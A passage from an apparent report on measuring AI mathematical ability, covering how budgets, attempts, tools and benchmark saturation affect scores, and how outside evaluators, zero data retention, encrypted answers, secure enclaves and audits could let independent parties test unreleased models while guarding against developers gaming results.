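The Erdős benchmark also shows how much a score depends on spending. Adamczewski and Bloom list the cost of every success by the pre-release Astra, including those in extra attempts with larger budgets. We can use this list to estimate how many conjectures Astra would settle under different spending limits if it attempted each one once. For example, it disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, but only two of those cost less than $100, so with a $100 limit that conjecture counts as a third of a success in the estimate.

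| Limit per attempt | Expected successes out of 68 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.3 | 0.5% |
| $200 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| $300 | 2.0 | 2.9% |
| $700 | 2.9 | 4.3% |
| $1,400 | 3.2 | 4.7% |

These estimates are rough. Astra had access to its remaining budget, so it might have worked differently with only $100. Some of the extra attempts probably stopped before reaching $700 or $1,400, which would make the last two figures too low. But the same model can evidently score from almost zero to nearly 5% on these problems, depending on how much the evaluator spends.

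A token limit can also become too low as models improve. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised FrontierMath's limit tenfold, to a million tokens per problem, because models were increasingly exceeding the old one. It reran only a selection of recent, strong models, so an older model's score may come from a run under the old limit.

The number of attempts also matters. One run of GPT-5 solved 29% of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, while Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that 32 runs solved 46% between them. The higher figure overstates what a user would get, because a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which run is right. If the proofs are written in Lean, a computer can check them all and keep a valid one, so it is fair to count a success in any attempt as long as the evaluator includes the cost of every attempt.

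Tools can let a model solve problems that it could not solve with extra attempts alone. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model solved in any of its runs, and Epoch AI attributes this to web search, which only that system had. Search can help because some of the benchmark's problems require adapting a published result, although the answers are not simple to look up.

### Comparing systems with each other and with people

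Some of the improvement from Astra's seven problems in October to ProofCouncil's nine may come from combining different companies' models rather than from the harness. First Proof lists five models inside ProofCouncil: two versions of Astra, two Claude models and one Gemini model. To measure the effect of the harness alone, First Proof would have to run ProofCouncil with Astra in every role.

The unit of the budget can also favour one system. A limit in dollars gives a cheap model more computation than an expensive one, which is reasonable if readers want to know what their money will buy. But the result changes when a company cuts its prices. A limit in tokens avoids this, but it counts a token from a small model the same as one from a large model that costs far more to run.

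Technical faults can look like mathematical failures. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, network errors and timeouts affected 8 of the 48 problems. Epoch AI generally counted these as wrong, and Grok 4 got one problem right, a score of 2%. It might have solved some of the eight without the errors and timeouts. Epoch AI published the number of errors, so readers can take them into account.

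Comparisons with people need even more care. First Proof gave AI systems 24 hours for all ten problems, while the human contributors had taken days to months on a single one. But contributors' reported times are poor measures of difficulty. Ted Slaman and Dariusz Kalociński needed several days for their problem in computability theory, but one referee thought an expert who knew certain earlier papers could solve it in a few hours.

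The contributors also had to find out what was true before they could prove it. Richard Schwartz's problem, about the shortest possible paper Möbius band, gave the AI systems the answer, √3, and asked for a proof. The systems also had the information that the problem came from a test whose human proofs were at most eight pages long. A mathematician doing research has neither advantage. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Daniel Litt saying that the crucial smaller results in his own work are often much harder to discover than to prove.

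Anyone who claims that an AI system beats mathematicians should report what each side knew at the start, how much time each had, and whether the mathematicians could use a computer or look up papers.

### When a test becomes too easy

The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025. Fourteen months later it was 97.6%, which OpenAI rounded to 98%.

| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
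|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | Original | About 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Original | 10% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | About 35% |
| GPT-5.5 | Corrected | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% |

This rise reflects both better models and corrections to the problems. Astra could have scored 97.6% on the original set only by reproducing some of its mistakes. Testing conditions also varied. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro by hand in a web app with search, whereas its standard setup gives a model only Python. Even so, models improved greatly, with the best scores rising from 5% to 38% before the audit and from 73% to 97.6% after it.

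Tier 4 can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. Astra got 40 of 41 problems right, so a much better model could gain only one more mark. Astra's true success rate on similar problems could be anywhere from about 87% to almost 100%.

Evaluators could write harder problems with known answers, but fewer people would be able to check them. The audit found errors in 38% of Tier 4 problems, even though specialists had written and vetted them. Open problems have no stored answer that could be wrong, and they can be harder than any problem mathematicians have solved. For these reasons, both evaluators and developers have turned to them, although they are the problems AGMAI least wants companies to use up.

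Some tests based on open problems ask the model for an object that a program can check, such as a graph with certain properties, but the object may not exist. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, 10–40% of the problems in Epoch AI's earlier collection of open problems may be unsolvable for this reason. FrontierMath Erdős avoids this by accepting a disproof as well as a proof. Epoch AI also removed two problems from the earlier collection in July 2026 because the checking programs could not reliably recognise correct solutions.

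Very hard tests can also fail to distinguish between weaker models. Four of the five models in the first Erdős run scored zero, so the test could not rank those four. For later models, the test shrinks as people solve its problems. By 29 October, 51 of the 68 conjectures in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark were still unsolved.

First Proof avoids both saturation and reused problems by collecting ten new, solved problems for each batch. This makes scores from different batches hard to compare, but First Proof could make progress easier to measure by running an old model on each new batch. Referees would have to grade ten more solutions each time, but ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost only $117 to run in June.

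### What a reported score should state

- **Problems:** the version of the test, the number of problems, any known errors, and who had seen the problems or answers.
- **Model:** its exact name and reasoning setting, and whether the public can use it.
- **Harness and tools:** every model the harness calls, and whether it had web search, code or Lean.
- **Budget:** the limits on time and tokens or money, and what the run actually cost, including failures.
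- **Attempts:** how many the system made at each problem, and how it or the evaluator chose the final answer.
- **Human help:** the prompts, and anything people did after the run began.
- **Grading:** who or what graded the work, what counted as a pass, and separate results for correctness, exposition and citation.
- **Missing results:** how many problems the system left blank or lost to technical faults, and how the evaluator counted them.
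- **Uncertainty:** the margin of error, especially for a test with only ten or fifty problems.

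## Can outsiders test an unreleased model under their own control?

Outsiders can choose the problems, send them to an unreleased model and grade the answers, as Epoch AI has done. But the model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer could read the problems. Using each problem only once makes such a leak nearly harmless. Outsiders cannot yet check what happens on the developer's side, so they have to trust the developer about which model answered and whether anyone helped.

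### What each side wants to keep secret

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a "mutual privacy problem", in which the developer and the evaluator each need information that the other wants to keep secret. The developer protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who stole them could run the model. It also protects its methods, such as how the model uses extra computation on a hard question. The evaluator protects its problems and answers, which could otherwise end up in training data.

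As a compromise, evaluators usually send questions over the internet to a model on the developer's servers. The developer keeps the weights but receives every question. Because DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, has open weights, Epoch AI could avoid this by running it on another company's servers "for data security". That company's service failed so often that Epoch AI scored the model on a random sample of 100 FrontierMath problems instead of the full set. A developer is unlikely to give another company the weights of an unreleased model.

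The evaluator also needs to know which model it is testing. A developer might submit one version for the test and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the engine ran. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

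First Proof's organisers test only public models because they want to know exactly what people did during a test, let anyone repeat it, and inform mathematicians about tools they can use. The arrangements below meet these aims to different degrees, and an evaluator can combine several of them.

| Arrangement | Who holds the problems | Who runs the test | Who grades | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
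| Access before release | Evaluator, until the test | Evaluator, on the developer's servers | Evaluator | Problems, to the developer |
| Access with zero data retention | Evaluator, until the test | Evaluator, on the developer's servers | Evaluator | Problems, if the developer breaks its promise |
| Encrypted answers published in advance | Everyone; only the evaluator has the answers | Developer | Evaluator, or nobody | Answers, if somebody breaks the encryption |
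| Fresh problems used once | Evaluator, until the test | Evaluator | Evaluator | Problems, shortly before they become public anyway |
| Promise to release the model or logs | Depends on the test | Developer or evaluator | Evaluator, and later anyone | Developer's methods, through the logs |

### Access before release

Epoch AI reports results on its own benchmarks only for models it can run itself, so it has none for models that a company used only internally, such as Google's older PaLM and Gopher. But a developer can give Epoch AI access to a model before releasing it publicly.

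Epoch AI tested Google's AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath Tier 4 while access to the system was restricted and selected mathematicians were trying it out. The problems passed through Google's system, so Google's developers could have seen them and the system's working files during the test, but they did not look.

Epoch AI had less control over the computation. Its standard test limits the number of tokens, but the co-mathematician used Google's own tools, with up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit. It solved 48% of the problems, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it was built on, had solved 19%. *AI co-mathematician* acknowledges that the system probably cost more to run than the systems Epoch AI had tested before. The result measures the whole system, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better design and how much from extra computation.

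Epoch AI had much more control when it tested the pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra on open Erdős conjectures, because it used its own harness and budget. It also had no problems or solutions to keep secret, because the conjectures were already public and unsolved. At least for the first models an evaluator tests, open problems therefore remove its privacy concerns, though not the developer's.

Later models are harder to test this way, because their developers know which 68 conjectures are on the list. A developer could spend a large sum solving a few of them privately and train its next model on the proofs. That model could then reproduce them within the $300 limit. Adamczewski and Bloom say their design addresses every weakness they identify in announced results except contamination. An evaluator could reduce the risk of contamination by choosing new conjectures shortly before each test.

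Developers sometimes pay for these tests. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists Google DeepMind as a client for the co-mathematician test and xAI as a client for evaluations in 2025. It does not list the Astra test, but it may omit work worth less than $30,000. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4, a public model, it accepted payment and computing credits but signed no confidentiality agreement and promised to publish the result, whatever it was. It then published Grok 4's very low score on Tier 4. Epoch AI probably does not depend on any one developer's fees, since the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave it $22.7 million in October 2026 alone.

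A developer can choose which models to submit even if the evaluator has editorial independence. These tests are voluntary, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer who dislikes the evaluator's terms can refuse to take part. A company could ask for a test only when it expected a good score. Epoch AI could then report every result honestly and still make internal models as a group look better than they are.

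Time should be less of an obstacle. Outside safety testers typically get one or two weeks with a model before its release, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. For example, SecureBio, which studies biological risks, had eight days with early versions of GPT-5.5. First Proof ran five systems in four days in October and published the grades nine days later. Finding the problems took longer, occupying August and September, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). An evaluator with problems ready could therefore test an unreleased model in the time developers already allow for safety tests, and finish grading after its access ended.

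Giving an outside evaluator access to a model before release meets part of First Proof's demand for clarity, because the evaluator writes the prompts and nobody on its side helps the model. However, nobody else can repeat the test, and the results do not show mathematicians what they can do with the tools they have.

### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the developer promises not to store what the evaluator sends. First Proof did not have this protection when it tested candidate problems for its first batch. The organisers had turned off the setting that let companies train on their conversations, but Abouzaid and colleagues knew that Google would still keep the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. They understood the terms to let Google keep a conversation for up to three years if a human reviewer had looked at it.

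For the second batch, the contributors tried models with zero data retention through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models. They had to leave out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which then solved five of the ten problems in the official test. If they had been able to try it first, they might have rejected some of those five as too easy, and its score would probably have been lower. A developer that does not offer zero data retention can therefore gain an unintended advantage in a test like this.

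Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify that a developer had kept such a promise. The creators of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, deal with this by keeping two hidden sets of problems. They use a "semi-private" set to test commercial models such as o3, accepting that it might leak, and never send the fully private set to a developer's servers. This protects the private set but means that the strongest commercial models are never tested on it.

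Developers may also want to read evaluators' requests, because someone testing a model's hacking ability could misuse it. Questions about breaking codes pose a similar danger, but most mathematics questions don't, so zero data retention should be easier to grant for a mathematics test.

Zero data retention only protects problems. It does nothing to show who helped the model, let others repeat the test or give mathematicians access.

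### Encrypted answers and fresh problems

First Proof encrypted its answers in February 2026, so anyone could attempt the problems without seeing the solutions, and the organisers could later show that they had written the answers in advance. This also made it easy to include internal models, because OpenAI and Google could run their own models without revealing anything about them.

But the organisers did not control those runs, and outsiders could not tell how much OpenAI's staff had helped its model. Encrypting the answers therefore met none of First Proof's later aims. The organisers kept a similar format only for an informal experiment in June, for which Abouzaid and colleagues asked participants for a complete transcript and a record of the cost.

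In the February paper, the organisers also proposed something closer to a controlled test of internal models. They were "open to devising agreements" to test AI models on the next set of problems before making them public. They decided against testing internal models that spring, but the procedure they built for public models would work for internal ones too. The teams that entered a harness supplied the passwords First Proof needed to reach the companies' models. To enter an internal model, a developer would only have to issue a temporary password.

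The developer would receive the ten problems during the test, but First Proof published its June problems less than two weeks after testing began and never planned to use them again. After that, a copy left on the developer's servers could do little harm. This protection requires mathematicians to supply ten new problems for every batch.

A developer could still cheat during the test by secretly routing the questions to a larger system or having its own mathematicians look at them. It could do the same when First Proof tests a public model, but then a suspicious reader could send the same question to the model on sale and compare the answers. Nobody outside the company could make that comparison with an internal model. A deadline of a few hours would leave less time for human help, but it would not stop a company from using a larger system.

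### A promise to release the model or its logs

A developer could agree to release the tested model by a certain date. If it kept the promise, anyone could repeat the test and use the model, which would meet First Proof's remaining aims, though late. The evaluator could also hold back the score until the release, so that the developer could not use the score to advertise a model that was not yet available. But then the test would give the public no early notice of what internal models can do.

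The released model must be the one the evaluator tested, which was not the case with OpenAI's o3. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary label that identifies it without revealing how the model works. A label would help honest developers avoid confusion, but the evaluator would still have to trust that the company had attached it to the right model. The evaluator could repeat a ten-problem test after the release, but this would reveal only a large change.

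Outsiders could learn what the model did from its logs, without access to the model itself. Developers may not want to publish the logs in full, because competitors could learn from the model's reasoning. For ten of its October results, OpenAI published what it called "reasoning traces", but Leech and colleagues object to the name because these were only compressed summaries. A useful agreement would therefore specify in advance which records the developer will publish, and when. An evaluator that runs the test can at least keep its own copy of every prompt and answer.

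### Hiding the problems and the model from each other

A neutral third party could see both the problems and the model and report only the result. Bucknall and colleagues think that this needs no new technology, but that developers may be unwilling to give up so much control. Both sides would also have to trust the third party.

Special hardware could replace some of that trust. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that can run a program on data without letting the computer's owner see either. In principle, the developer could supply its model and the evaluator could supply its problems without either seeing what the other had supplied. In an early demonstration that Bucknall and colleagues describe, the evaluator could still see the model's architecture, and the method worked only for benchmarks. The second limit would not matter much here, since the evaluator wants to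 run a mathematics benchmark.

Google DeepMind announced a pilot of this kind in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents "cryptographically secure environments" as a way to build trust in benchmark results for proprietary models. If the method worked for the largest models, it would protect an evaluator's problems much better than a promise to delete them. If the chip could certify which program it was running, the method could also confirm which model had answered. Mathematicians would still have no access to that model.

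### What auditors could check

A test shows how a model performs on certain problems, but not what the developer did beforehand. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors check developers' safety and security claims, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". They would examine models in internal use as well as public ones. Depending on the audit, they could also interview staff and inspect training processes and records of the company's computing use. They could visit the company's premises to view the most sensitive material under a confidentiality agreement.

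The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, would let auditors see more and rely less on the company's word. The highest would let them rule out any significant deception, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

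With the same access, an auditor could answer several questions about mathematics that cannot be settled by outside testing. They could check whether a benchmark's problems or Tristan Buckmaster's Codex sessions had entered the training data. They could also confirm how many problems OpenAI's model attempted before the October release, how OpenAI chose them and how much computation the failed attempts used. OpenAI would not have to publish its prompts or training data.

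Brundage and colleagues justify such intrusive access by the harm that unsafe AI could do, but an inflated mathematics score does far less harm. Their argument is stronger where mathematical ability affects security, as when a model can find weaknesses in encryption. For most of mathematics, audits would probably have to be voluntary, and developers might agree to them because they want people to believe their results.

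Auditing also conflicts with First Proof's idea of openness. An auditor may publish a conclusion and keep the evidence confidential, while First Proof publishes everything so that readers can judge for themselves. An audit could establish that nobody had helped a model, but mathematicians would have to trust the auditor and could not repeat the test or use the model.

Some of the proposal's rules would improve mathematics tests without requiring any special access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to developers, and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. First Proof already places a similar restriction on its contributors. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Evaluators could pay for tests of internal models from a common fund supported by several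 developers and charities, instead of charging the company whose model they are testing.
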